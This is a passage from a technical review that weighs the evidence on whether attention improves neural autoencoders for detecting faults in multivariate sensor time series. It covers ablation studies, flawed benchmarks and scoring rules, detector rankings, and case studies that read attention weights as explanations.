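Attention then mixes the latent codes of different time steps, using weights computed from the raw readings. Let $X$ be the raw window, with one row per time step, and $Z$ the latent code. Each head $i$ has its own learned matrices, and the outputs of the eight heads are joined and multiplied by a further matrix:

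$$C_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_i^Q)(XW_i^K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right) Z\,W_i^V, \qquad C = [C_1, \dots, C_8]\,W^O$$

By default $d_K$ is 1, so every query (a row of $XW_i^Q$) and every key (a row of $XW_i^K$) is a single number. A head scores a pair of time steps by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other.

The decoder, which also has two recurrent layers, rebuilds the window from the mixture $C$. To cover a whole recording, the detector moves the window forward one step at a time and averages the overlapping outputs. For the ablation, Correia and colleagues removed the attention step and passed $Z$ straight to the decoder.

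They had no naturally occurring labelled faults, so they staged five kinds on the test bench: they entered the wrong wheel diameter, switched the driving mode from comfort to sport, turned off regenerative braking, replaced the battery with a simulator, and reduced the cooling. They tested the resulting 60 faulty driving cycles alongside 600 normal ones.

The table shows the 2023 results and the results of a later ablation in *TeVAE*. The *TeVAE* figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations.

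| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-VAE without attention, one seed | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| MA-VAE, seed 1 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| MA-VAE, seed 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| MA-VAE, seed 3 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| TeVAE without attention | 0.98 ± 0.02 | 0.42 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.01 |
| TeVAE | 0.92 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.66 ± 0.04 |

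The original ablation compared the first two rows. The version without attention caught 21 of the 60 faulty cycles (a recall of 0.35), with no false alarms. The full network caught 33, and its precision implies about three false alarms.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common faults are. Correia and colleagues estimate that faults are much rarer on a real test bench than in their test set. If one cycle in a hundred were faulty, three false alarms per 600 normal cycles would make nearly half of all alarms false.

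The other seeds make the gain in F1 look less secure. With seed 3, the full network scored only 0.56, barely more than the 0.52 without attention. Most of that shortfall came from the threshold, because the best possible threshold would have given seed 3 an F1 of 0.70. The area under the curve doesn't depend on the threshold, and it stayed between 0.64 and 0.67 for all three seeds, compared with 0.52 without attention. It is therefore better evidence of a real gain, although the 2023 paper has only one run without attention.

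TeVAE, which fills that gap, has the same layout as MA-VAE but uses 64 latent numbers per time step instead of 16. Correia and colleagues trained it with and without attention, using three seeds for each version. Their test set now had 698 normal cycles and 47 faulty ones, covering four kinds of fault and no longer including the sport-mode fault. Attention raised F1 by 0.11 and the area by 0.10, several times the difference expected by chance given the spread across seeds.

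The average delay before an alarm also fell, from 577 to 418 seconds. Part of that drop comes from the higher recall, because a missed fault counts as a delay lasting until the end of the recording.

This is good evidence that attention helps this detector on this kind of data. However, the same team ran both studies on similar recordings from the same test bench, so this is not an independent replication. Varying the random seed also doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from having few faults. The gain in recall is about seven more faulty cycles detected out of 47, and many of the 47 share a cause.

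### What might explain the gain

Parameter count is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. If the values are as short as the keys, as in the standard design that Correia and colleagues follow, attention adds roughly 500 parameters to MA-VAE and 1,300 to TeVAE, while the recurrent layers have millions.

A more plausible explanation is that attention passes fewer numbers to the decoder. In TeVAE, eight heads with one-number values pass on eight numbers per time step, while the version without attention gives the decoder all 64 latent numbers. Passing on fewer numbers might make faults harder to reconstruct, whatever the attention weights are. However, in an experiment where each key and value has eight numbers, the heads together pass on 64 numbers and F1 is still 0.69 ± 0.01, which counts against this explanation.

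Tuning may have favoured the version with attention. In 2023, Correia and colleagues found that a latent code of 64 numbers worked best among the sizes they tried, but they reported this comparison only for the network with attention. In TeVAE, reducing the latent code to eight numbers raised F1 to 0.75 ± 0.03, again with attention. Neither paper gives results for other latent sizes without attention, so tuning the network without it might close some of the gap.

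Averaging is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Attention gives the decoder a weighted average of codes from the whole window at every time step, which could smooth away short faults or supply useful context even if the weights were poorly chosen. Correia and colleagues did not test a version with equal weights, which would show how much the learned weights contribute.

The drop in performance without attention does not rule out the bypass phenomenon, although they also conclude that it does. A network that ignored its latent code and relied on attention would also get worse when attention was removed. They make a better argument from the design, in which every value comes from the latent code.

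### More faults detected, but few more traced to the right sensor

Correia and colleagues also measured whether TeVAE identifies the sensor at fault. TeVAE computes a separate negative log-probability for each channel. At the first time step where the total score crosses the threshold, it selects the channel with the highest value. They count the selection as correct if that channel is on a list of those affected by the staged fault. Root-cause precision is the number of correct selections divided by the number of alarms, so every false alarm counts as an incorrect selection.

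By this measure the version without attention did better, with 0.85 ± 0.04 against 0.63 ± 0.18. The two figures have different denominators, however, because the full network raises more alarms. A technician might care more about the share of all faults that the system both detects and attributes correctly. Recall divided by precision equals the number of alarms per fault, so

$$\frac{\text{faults detected and correctly attributed}}{\text{all faults}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{root-cause precision}$$

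This gives about 0.36 without attention (0.42 / 0.98 × 0.85) and about 0.39 with it (0.57 / 0.92 × 0.63). These are products of averages, so they only approximate the average over runs. In a typical run, the network without attention detected about 20 of the 47 faults and named a correct channel for 17. With attention, it detected about 27 and named a correct channel for 18. Attention therefore added about seven detections, but only about one more fault with a correctly named channel.

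Attention did not necessarily make the network worse at attributing any given fault, because the two versions flag different cases. The additional faults that the full network catches may be the subtle ones, where no channel stands out. The difficulty of attribution also depends on the kind of fault. A wrong wheel diameter affects only the vehicle speed, so just one of the 13 possible answers is correct. Replacing the battery affects two voltages and two currents, so four answers are correct. Attribution is therefore harder for a detector that catches more wheel faults.

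The experiments with longer keys fit this explanation. As the keys grew from one number to 512, recall fell from 0.57 to 0.50 and root-cause precision rose from 0.63 to 0.78, but the share of faults both detected and correctly attributed stayed between 0.36 and 0.39. Other changes affected this share, which rose to about 0.53 when Correia and colleagues trained TeVAE on 64 hours of recordings instead of 512, a bigger difference than attention made.

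The fall in root-cause precision is uncertain. The difference of 0.22 is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs per version. In its comparison with other detectors, *TeVAE* also lists a root-cause precision of 0.76 ± 0.08 for what appears to be the same model, with every other figure at that threshold unchanged. If 0.76 is right, attention raised the share of correctly attributed faults from 0.36 to 0.47.

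TeVAE's attribution comes entirely from the per-channel probabilities. Its attention weights are computed over time steps and cannot identify a channel, so none of these figures tests them. The ablation does show that a component can improve detection substantially without a matching improvement in attribution.

### Attention over a few recent states

An earlier ablation largely removes the problem of parameter count. *A Deep Neural Network for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced MSCRED, which rebuilds relations between sensors instead of their readings. For every pair of sensors, it multiplies the two readings at each time step in a short segment and adds up the products. The results form a square matrix, which the network processes like an image. Convolutional layers encode the matrix, recurrent layers track how it changes, and a decoder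 rebuilds it. The anomaly score is the number of entries that the network rebuilds badly.

Attention in MSCRED combines the current hidden state with a few recent ones. With $H^t$ as the current state written out as a vector, the weight of an earlier state $H^i$ is

$$\alpha^i = \frac{\exp(H^t \cdot H^i / 5)}{\sum_k \exp(H^t \cdot H^k / 5)}$$

The attention formula has no trainable parameters, so the networks with and without attention have the same number of them. Zhang and colleagues tested both networks on 30 artificial series and on data from 36 sensors in a power plant.

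| Data | Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Without attention | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Artificial | With attention | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Power plant | Without attention | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Power plant | With attention | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

The figures are averages over five runs, with no measure of spread, and each test set contains only five anomalies. Every recall value in the table is a multiple of 0.04, which would fit a count of whole anomalies out of 25 (five in each of five runs). If so, attention raised the number of detections from 19 to 20 on the artificial data and from 18 to 20 at the power plant. The accuracy gain was larger on the artificial data, where most of it came from fewer false alarms. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold, which Zhang and colleagues chose to maximise F1 on a validation period. They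 also tested MSCRED on two data sets with 10 and 11 anomalies, but report no ablation on them.

As further support, Zhang and colleagues show that older states receive less weight during anomalies than in normal operation. They interpret this as sensitivity to changes in the system. But the formula gives more weight to states similar to the current one, so such a shift is likely whenever the state changes. The finding doesn't show that the shift helps detection.

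Tayeh, Aburakhia and colleagues (2022), in *An Attention-based ConvLSTM Autoencoder with Dynamic Thresholding for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, built on this approach to detect anomalies in a milling machine. Their network, ACLAE-DT, uses similar matrices but has additive attention with learned parameters. They trained it with windows of 10, 30 and 60 time steps, and again reported averages of five runs without the spread. Attention raised F1 from 0.91 to 0.92, from 0.90 to 0.93, and from 0.98 to 1.00, respectively.

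These gains are close to the rounding error in the results. The full network with the shortest window and the reduced network with the middle one have the same reported precision (0.95) and recall (0.88), but their reported F1 scores are 0.92 and 0.90. The F1 formula gives 0.91 for both. Averaging over runs could account for a small discrepancy, but this one is about as large as the gains.

The data set is also small. It covers 18 milling experiments, four of which produced a part that failed inspection, and the detector classifies many overlapping windows from each experiment. Scores are near 1.00, so attention can improve them only slightly. Tayeh and colleagues added attention to keep performance steady as sequences grow longer, but the gain doesn't rise consistently with window length.

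### Replacing the learned weights with a plain average

In *No Scale Left Behind*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the control that the Mercedes-Benz studies lack. Their autoencoder, MSCAD, has three branches that divide each window into pieces of 4, 16 and 64 time steps. Between the encoders and decoders, attention lets each branch use the codes of the other two. They tested MSCAD on TSB-AD, a public benchmark with 530 series, using the same settings for every series and three seeds for most versions of the model.

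Their main measure, VUS-PR, is similar to the area under the precision-recall curve but also tolerates small errors in timing. It requires no threshold.

| What connects the branches | VUS-PR |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5051 |
| Additional layers, but no exchange between branches | 0.5073 ± 0.0017 |
| Plain average of the other branches' codes | 0.5324 ± 0.0014 |
| Maximum of the other branches' codes | 0.5321 ± 0.0017 |
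| Attention | 0.5356 ± 0.0018 |

The second row shows that the additional layers contribute almost nothing by themselves. Exchanging information between the branches helps, but a plain average gives about nine tenths of the improvement from attention. The learned weights add only 0.003, about twice the standard deviation across seeds. An ablation that only removed attention would have made it appear responsible for the whole gain of 0.03.

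Even that gain may be an overestimate. Another comparison in the paper, of networks with different numbers of attention blocks, lists a score of 0.52 for the network with none. Using that score would roughly halve the gain, though the average would still provide most of it. Attention also made a full run over the benchmark slower, taking 24.8 hours compared with 11.2 hours without any exchange.

MSCAD processes every channel separately, so its attention cannot learn relations between sensors. Learned weights might matter more in a detector like TeVAE, whose queries and keys combine all 13 channels. But the result makes it risky to assume that attention improves detection by selecting the relevant parts of the input.

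In *Surprised by Attention* (2026), the detector's anomaly score includes the error in forecasting the query vectors. Removing that error from the score lowered VUS-PR by 0.055 on 20 series. Adding a measure of how far the attention weights diverged from their predicted pattern to the score brought no consistent gain on any metric.

*ChronosAD* (2026) describes a different kind of model, built on the pretrained encoder of Chronos, a forecasting model. Its area under the ROC curve, which compares detections with false alarms across all thresholds, fell from 97.17% to 95.77% without attention and to 78.83% without the pretrained encoder. The benefit of attention varied between data sets and was large for some heart recordings.

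### Whether the position of attention matters

The gains in these studies range from almost zero to about 0.17 in F1, and the largest come from attention on the latent code. This doesn't establish that the latent code is the best place for attention, because the studies also differ in their data, networks and measures. A direct test would move the same attention component to different places in one network and train each version with several seeds. Vasili and colleagues tried several positions in their reactor model and preferred the latent code, but the evidence for fault detectors is mostly indirect.

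Correia and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz again provide the closest comparison on shared data. They used their powertrain recordings to train the earlier network of Pereira and Silveira, which passes context vectors to the decoder alongside its latent code. This network reached an F1 of 0.50 in the 2023 tests, slightly below the 0.52 of MA-VAE without attention. In the later tests, it reached an F1 of 0.58 ± 0.07, compared with 0.59 ± 0.01 for TeVAE without attention.

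A network with attention between the encoder and decoder did no better than a different network with no attention. The position of the attention is one possible reason, but the two networks also compress their inputs differently. For the network with attention, which is the older design, Correia and colleagues kept the published settings, which Pereira and Silveira had chosen for a single channel of solar data. They did not test this network with its attention removed, and the attention may well have helped it.

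In a more controlled experiment with the MSCAD autoencoder, Guo, Zhang and colleagues restricted the direction in which branches could share information. When each branch could draw only on branches with longer pieces, VUS-PR fell to 0.5112. When each could draw only on branches with shorter pieces, it fell to 0.5041, about the same as with no exchange. Both one-way versions used plain averages instead of learned weights, but two-way averaging scored 0.5324, so the restriction on direction accounts for most of the loss. In this autoencoder, which branches could exchange information mattered far more than whether the network learned the weights.

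## Benchmark comparisons with models that lack attention

A benchmark ranks complete detectors, which differ not only in whether they use attention but also in their other layers, their training and how they compute the anomaly score. Unlike an ablation, it therefore cannot isolate the effect of attention. It can show whether an engineer would catch more faults with a detector that uses attention than with a simpler one.

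Current rankings suggest that the best-known detectors built on attention are no more accurate than models without it. These detectors did well in early comparisons, but many of those comparisons used a scoring rule that rewards guessing, on data sets with serious flaws.

### A scoring rule that rewards guessing

Point adjustment counts every time step of an anomaly as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. Suppose a recording has 2,000 steps, 100 of which form a single anomaly, and a detector flags one step of the anomaly and 20 normal steps. With point adjustment, the detector has 100 correct detections instead of one, and still has 20 false alarms.

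| Scoring | Correct detections | False alarms | Missed steps | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1 | 20 | 99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The motive for the rule is sensible, since one alert is enough to send someone to the machine. But it credits a hit with the length of the whole anomaly, while each false alarm counts as a single step. (The Mercedes-Benz ablations avoid this imbalance by counting whole driving cycles in both cases.)

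Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random scores can benefit from the imbalance. If a random score stays below the threshold with probability $\delta$ at each step, it hits an anomaly of $L$ steps at least once with probability $1-\delta^L$. In a recording of 20,000 steps with one anomaly of 1,000 steps, a threshold that random scores exceed 0.5 percent of the time gives a more than 99 percent chance of a hit and about 95 false alarms among the 19,000 normal steps. One hit counts all 1,000 anomalous steps as detected, so the adjusted F1 is then about 0.95. This case is realistic because anomalies in the common benchmarks generally last between 100 and 5,000 steps.

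Adjusted scores are also a poor guide to unadjusted ones. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of −0.59 between the two across several published detectors and three naive baselines on SWaT, a set of recordings from a water treatment testbed.

Kim and colleagues found that an untrained network with small random weights had an unadjusted F1 comparable to those of trained detectors. Such a network outputs values near zero, so its reconstruction error is roughly the size of the input, which is enough to catch faults that show up as unusually large readings.

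### Flawed data sets and a curated replacement

The benchmark recordings were often too easy. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, tried to solve each of the 367 series in a popular Yahoo benchmark with one line of code. Their rule flags a reading when the jump from the previous reading is large compared with recent jumps. It solved 316 series, or 86 percent. They searched for the best settings separately for each series, so the rule is not a working detector. Still, success on these series is weak evidence that a detector needs a neural network, let alone attention.

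Wu and Keogh describe three further flaws. In some recordings, far too much of the data is anomalous. In several from NASA, for example, one continuous anomaly fills more than half the test data. Some labels are inconsistent, as in a Yahoo series where one sudden drop is marked as an anomaly but an almost identical one is not. Anomalies also often fall near the end of a recording, which favours any detector that tends to flag the last readings.

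Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024) concluded in their survey, *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, that there was still no reliable way to compare detectors.

*The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, the benchmark used in the MSCAD experiments. Liu and Paparrizos collected series from 40 data sets and kept 1,070 after removing those with obvious flaws. Designers tune their detectors on one group of series and report results on another, which has 350 single-channel and 180 multichannel series. The main measure is VUS-PR, without point adjustment. The selection may favour existing methods a little, because Liu and Paparrizos chose single channels from larger recordings partly by how well existing detectors scored on them.

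Random guessing has rarely come close to the best real detector on VUS-PR. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran random detectors on 250 series from a different archive. A single random attempt came within 10 percent of the best real detector's VUS-PR, or beat it, on only 2 percent of the series. Picking the best of 41 attempts raised this to 8 percent. Under affiliation-F1, another replacement for point-adjusted scoring, the best of 41 attempts met the same threshold on 98 percent of the series.

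### Anomaly Transformer

Anomaly Transformer, from 2022, is an important test case because attention affects its alarm by construction. It is a self-attention network that rebuilds its input, and it compares two sets of weights over time steps. One is the ordinary learned attention. The other, called the prior, favours neighbouring steps. The design assumes that a normal step is related to many others across the window, whereas an anomaly is related mainly to the steps right beside it. The learned attention of an anomaly should therefore look more like the prior. The anomaly score at step $t$ is

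$$s_t = w_t \,\lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2$$

where $w_t$ is larger when the two sets of weights are more alike. The factor is the same for every channel, so it cannot identify a sensor.

Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Quo Vadis, Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection?*, tested this detector against much simpler ones, including a single basic self-attention block and principal component analysis (PCA). PCA projects the readings at each time step onto a few fixed directions and uses the remaining error as the score. It is equivalent to an autoencoder with only linear layers, which is about the simplest autoencoder possible. The table gives F1 with point adjustment, then without it, for SWaT, WADI (a water distribution testbed, with all 127 sensors) and SMD (a set of server recordings).

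| Detector | SWaT | WADI | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.963 → 0.218 | 0.783 → 0.101 | 0.894 → 0.080 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.941 → 0.765 | 0.560 → 0.209 | 0.923 → 0.426 |
| Single self-attention block | 0.854 → 0.787 | 0.471 → 0.289 | 0.781 → 0.489 |
| PCA | 0.895 → 0.833 | 0.621 → 0.501 | 0.921 → 0.572 |

Without point adjustment, the basic block beats Anomaly Transformer on all three data sets, and PCA beats both. With the adjustment, Anomaly Transformer beats the basic block by 0.09 to 0.14, but random scores beat Anomaly Transformer on two of the three data sets, so its lead over the basic block is not clear evidence that its more elaborate use of attention helps.

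The comparison has weaknesses. Sarfraz and colleagues set each detector's threshold to the value that worked best on the test data, which no operator could do. They trained the basic block to forecast readings instead of reconstructing them. They also consider SWaT too unreliable for further use as a benchmark, although the ranking is the same on the other two data sets.

Their second experiment bears more directly on attention. They trained a plain linear model to imitate the outputs of each of several networks, then used the linear model to detect anomalies. For the self-attention block, F1 fell only from 0.787 to 0.772 on SWaT and from 0.534 to 0.521 on a 112-sensor version of WADI. For TranAD, a larger detector with attention, F1 stayed at 0.80 on SWaT and rose from 0.511 to 0.572 on WADI. Attention computes new weights for each window, whereas a linear model applies the same coefficients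 to all of them, but on these data that flexibility barely improved detection.

### Current rankings

The newest large comparison on TSB-AD is *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, October 2026). *LEAP* introduces a detector of the same name, collects published scores for other detectors and reruns many of them with three seeds each. The table gives VUS-PR for a selection of the detectors. A random detector would score roughly 0.05, the share of time steps that are anomalous.

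| Detector | Attention | Several channels, published | Several channels, rerun | Single channel, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Yes | – | 0.518 | 0.619 |
| USAD, an adversarially trained autoencoder | No | 0.30 | 0.403 | 0.396 |
| TimesNet | No | 0.19 | 0.387 | 0.371 |
| Convolutional forecaster | No | 0.31 | 0.354 | 0.382 |
| PCA (on windows for single channels) | No | 0.31 | 0.269 | 0.417 |
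| Isolation Forest, which isolates points by random splits | No | 0.20 | 0.247 | – |
| TranAD | Yes | 0.18 | – | – |
| Anomaly Transformer | Yes | 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
| DCdetector | Yes | 0.09 | 0.096 | 0.088 |
| PatchTST, a forecaster | Yes | – | – | 0.457 |

The older detectors designed around attention are at the bottom of the table, well below PCA. Small gaps between scores mean little, since TimesNet's score doubled when Moya-Mota and colleagues reran it. Anomaly Transformer's published and repeated scores are almost identical, though careful tuning might still improve the model's results.

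LEAP and PatchTST, which rank near the top, also use attention. But iTransformer, another forecasting model with attention, scored 0.359 on single channels, barely above the 0.349 of DLinear, a linear forecaster. Whether a detector uses attention is therefore a very poor predictor of its rank.

Two of the newer detectors show that a model with attention can rank high for other reasons. *PaAno+* (2026) extends an earlier detector, PaAno, by encoding the series at several time scales and adding attention between variables. In the published scores that Moya-Mota and colleagues list, PaAno+ scores 0.55 on single-channel series, up from 0.51–0.53 for PaAno. These series have no other variables to attend to, so the gain must come from something else, most likely the extra time scales. On recordings with several channels, where the new attention could help, PaAno+ scores 0.42 and PaAno 0.43.

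The other is MSCAD, the autoencoder of Guo and colleagues, which has a VUS-PR of 0.536 over both groups of series. Averaged over the same series, PaAno scores about 0.48 and LEAP about 0.59, so MSCAD falls between them. But the version of MSCAD that uses a plain average instead of attention would also fall between them.

### Replacing attention with simpler layers

A third kind of experiment, between an ablation and a ranking, makes the same substitution in many models. In *Enhancing Transformer-based models for Long Sequence Time Series Forecasting via Structured Matrix*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the attention layers of ten models, most of them designed for forecasting, with structured matrices. These matrices still combine information from different time steps, but their learned coefficients stay the same for every window. Zhang and colleagues then used the models to detect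 anomalies in five older data sets.

Average F1 changed by between −3.2 and +0.8 percent for nine of the ten models and rose by 23.9 percent for the tenth, the original Transformer. That rise comes from one data set, SMD, where its F1 more than doubled. Across the other four, its F1 fell by about 4 percent on average.

Despite the small averages, four models lost more than 10 percent of their F1 on SMAP, a set of NASA spacecraft recordings, and one of them, Autoformer, lost 26 percent. Attention may have been useful there, but the experiment cannot confirm it because Zhang and colleagues also replaced the feed-forward layers.

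They suggest that attention matters little here because anomalies are rare. Attention compares every pair of time steps, and most pairs involve normal steps, which could dominate the weights and leave less weight for unusual ones. They did not test this explanation. The choice of data may also explain the result. The five datasets include the NASA and server recordings that Wu and Keogh criticised, and if most anomalies are easy to find, very different networks will find the same ones. Fixed coefficients may also combine the time steps well enough, which would be consistent with the MSCAD ablation.

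### A test on cloud telemetry

Attention did somewhat better in a recent comparison on less artificial data. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (Dhyani and Mukherjea, 2026) used four and a half months of monitoring data from IBM's cloud service, with labels from real incidents. It compared models by their NAB score, which rewards early detection and penalizes false alarms.

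| Detector | NAB score | Incidents caught, of 18 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder, improved | 21.27 ± 0.36 | 5 | 66 |
| Anomaly Transformer, reconstruction error only | 26.52 ± 0.71 | 6 | 163 |
| Anomaly Transformer, with attention in the score | 26.68 ± 0.63 | 6 | 155 |
| TimesNet | 29.05 ± 0.28 | 6 | 110 |

Anomaly Transformer scored higher than the improved recurrent autoencoder, which has no attention. It caught one more incident but raised more than twice as many false alarms. The autoencoder waits for several suspicious readings before it raises an alarm and then pauses, which probably explains part of the difference in false alarms. Its original version raised 121 false alarms. TimesNet, which also lacks attention, had the best score.

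The two middle rows are close to an ablation of the attention-based score. Adding a measure of changes in learned relationships raised the NAB score by 0.16, far less than the variation between runs. The gain also may not come from attention, because the second version also filters out anomalous inputs.

### Whether the anomaly score is to blame

Moya-Mota and colleagues argue that the poor results of older detectors reflect their training objectives and scores, "not an inherent limitation of attention as an encoder". In particular, an autoencoder can copy faults along with the rest of its input. LEAP prevents this by hiding part of the window. A self-attention encoder processes the visible parts, and the network predicts the hidden ones from other times and channels. LEAP rotates which parts it hides, so it scores every time step while that step is hidden. The score also includes other evidence,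 such as how far the window's code is from those of normal windows.

The results of Sarfraz and colleagues partly fit this argument. Without point adjustment, a basic self-attention block with an ordinary error score did better than Anomaly Transformer with its special score. But PCA did better than both, so a poor choice of score cannot be the whole explanation on those data.

LEAP, a detector with attention, leads the ranking in its own results, but these don't show that attention is the reason, because Moya-Mota and colleagues did not test simpler layers in its place. Their ablation added the parts of the score one by one, and each addition improved detection. Changing the depth or width of the self-attention network made no significant difference on 20 tuning series, and they attribute LEAP's gains mainly to its scoring. In one recording from a Mars rover, the self-attention network's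 prediction error alone had a VUS-PR of 0.09, while a simple measure of local shifts in the readings reached 0.88.

Despite its lead, LEAP was slower than USAD, taking an average of 946 seconds for each recording with several channels, at least 17 times as long. USAD was also more accurate on one set of motion-sensor recordings, by 0.28 in VUS-PR.

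## Case studies that read attention maps as explanations

The claim that attention weights explain a detector rests mostly on case studies. Designers train an autoencoder, give it a recording with a fault and plot the weights. In the most detailed studies, the weights change when a fault appears, but they rise in some cases and fall in others, and the designers decided what the change meant after seeing it.

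### Radiation sensors at a research reactor

Vasili and colleagues built their detector for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital instruments. Four of its six channels are radiation detectors, placed at the reactor pool, in the water system, in the control area and in the room's air monitor. The other two measure neutrons and so follow the reactor's power. Vasili and colleagues trained an LSTM autoencoder on about 50,000 seconds of normal operation from ten runs, with one reading per second.

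Vasili and colleagues wanted attention to replace the reconstruction error, which can spread from one sensor to the others, so the attention weights have to reveal the fault as well as explain it. To test the weights, they altered a normal 300-second recording in three ways. They made the pool detector drift throughout, gave the same detector a 50-second spike slightly above its normal range, or put spikes into all four radiation detectors, some of them at the same time.

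On the unaltered recording, all six sensors had similar weights. Under the drift, the pool detector's channel weight rose above those of the other sensors, but its time weights fell to about 0.145, while the other sensors' time weights stayed near 0.17. The spikes produced the same pattern.

Vasili and colleagues explain the contradiction by saying that the two sets of weights measure different things. On their account, a high channel weight means that a sensor matters more for the whole window, so the network has to focus on it to rebuild the window. A high time weight means that a reading is useful at a particular second, and readings that depart from normal patterns are less useful.

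The time weights don't fit this division well. Five weights of 0.17 and one of 0.145 add up to 0.995, which suggests that the time weights sum to one across the six channels at each second. (If they summed to one over the 20 seconds of a window, they would average 0.05.) If so, the time weights also compare the sensors, but separately at each second. Under the drift, the pool detector would then be the most important sensor over the whole window and the least important at every second of it, which is impossible if both sets of weights measure importance in the same sense. The detector's influence depends on how the network combines the two sets, which the plots do not show.

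Vasili and colleagues also suggest that the channel weight rises because the network identifies the faulty sensor as the source of the deviation. But the network computes the attention weights before it reconstructs the window, so they cannot be a response to the reconstruction error. Training used only normal windows, so the loss never depended on how the network weighted a faulty sensor. On a faulty window, the network applies the formula it learned to inputs unlike those in training. The resulting weights may still follow a regular pattern, but only tests on many faults could establish that.

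### How well the reactor weights located the faults

In the recording with a single spike, the pool detector's time weights were low for almost exactly the right period. The heat maps were wrong for the first three seconds and the last two. Vasili and colleagues report this as 95 percent detection accuracy.

It is unclear how they arrived at an accuracy of 95 percent. Five wrong seconds would give 90 percent over the 50 seconds of the spike, about 92 percent over the 60 seconds they analyse around it, and about 98 percent over the whole recording. To give 95 percent, the period would have to be 100 seconds. They also don't state how low a weight must fall before a second counts as faulty. The result describes the edges of one artificial spike in one sensor, so it is not an estimate of how often the detector would be right in use.

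The recording with several faults is a harder test. For the 20 seconds between 180 and 200, the channel weights were as follows.

| Sensor | Seconds with a fault | Channel weight |
|---|---|---|
| Water system | 20 | 1.91 |
| Control area | about 10 | 1.17 |
| Room air | 4 | 1.62 |
| The other three | 0 | lower |

The three faulty sensors have the three highest weights. A random ranking of six sensors would produce this result one time in 20, so it is encouraging for a single window. But the weights don't follow the duration of the faults. The air monitor has a much higher weight than the control-area detector, though it was faulty for less than half as long. The size of each spike might explain the order, but Vasili and colleagues don't compare the weights with the sizes. An operator who used the weights to rank the faults by seriousness could therefore get the order wrong.

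The weights appear to depend on more than the height of a reading. At about 50 seconds, the pool detector read slightly high while the reactor's power had not risen, and its time weight fell. At about 175 seconds, the detector again read slightly high, but the neutron count was also high, and the weight stayed normal. Vasili and colleagues conclude that the network treated the second case as an ordinary rise in power.

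An operator would want this behaviour, and it is the study's best evidence that the weights reflect relations between sensors, but it comes from only two moments. Other sensors seem to have been faulty around the second, and if the six weights share a fixed total, a fall in some raises the others. That could have returned the pool detector's weight to normal even if the neutron count had no effect.

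### Electricity use in buildings

Pydi and Advaith (2023), in *Attention Boosted Autoencoder for Building Energy Anomaly Detection*, put attention in front of the encoder, where it acts on the window itself. A window has $T$ hourly readings from $N$ channels. The network computes two attention maps from it: a $T \times T$ map $A_t$, which relates each hour to every other hour, and an $N \times N$ map $A_f$, which relates each channel to every other channel. Each map forms weighted sums of its own transformed version of the window, $V_t$ or $V_f$, and a small neural network $f_\theta$ merges the results into a new window:

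$$\tilde{X} = f_\theta\big(A_t V_t,\; A_f V_f\big)$$

The encoder then receives $\tilde{X}$ instead of the original readings. Pydi and Advaith intend a high weight to mean that a reading fits the relations learned in training, so an abnormal reading should have a low weight and contribute less to the reconstruction. The time weights of the reactor model have the same meaning, but its channel weights have the opposite one. The weights are also harder to interpret because the merging network can strengthen or weaken a reading after the attention step.

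They used three data sets. The first is an artificial year of hourly electricity use with a regular weekly pattern. They replaced the third week with an abnormal one and added one unusually high and one unusually low reading. Unlike most designers, they left the anomalies in the training data to test whether attention would stop the network from learning them.

Pydi and Advaith compared plots of the signals rebuilt by their network and by an autoencoder without attention that had a latent code of the same size. Both followed the normal weeks. In the abnormal week, the autoencoder without attention also rebuilt a peak early on Sunday morning, which the network with attention left out. The attention map was paler around the unusual spikes, as intended. They give no reconstruction errors, detection scores or repeated runs for this comparison, so the evidence that attention helped is a visible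 difference at one peak between one pair of networks.

The second data set simulates a room with two air conditioners that take turns. The anomaly is a Monday on which the wrong unit runs. The unit that should have been on had an unusually low reading that day, and its attention weight rose. By Pydi and Advaith's definition, a higher weight means that the reading fits the learned pattern better, yet they say that the low value triggered the increase. They don't explain why a spike should have the opposite effect.

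The attention map between the two units hardly changed, even though the anomaly was one unit running in place of the other. Pydi and Advaith interpret this as a sign that the values were normal and only their order was wrong. They therefore treat lower, higher and unchanged weights in this study all as evidence that the maps work.

The third data set contains real readings from eight air conditioners in an academic office building in Thailand. Pydi and Advaith chose the units partly because those in the same zone share the cooling load, and they expected the attention maps to show these links. Seven of the eight units have at least one neighbour in their zone. They describe a map in which most units drew mainly on their own readings and only one also drew on a neighbour. That link is plausible because the two units had similar patterns of use, but the map did not show most of the expected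 links.

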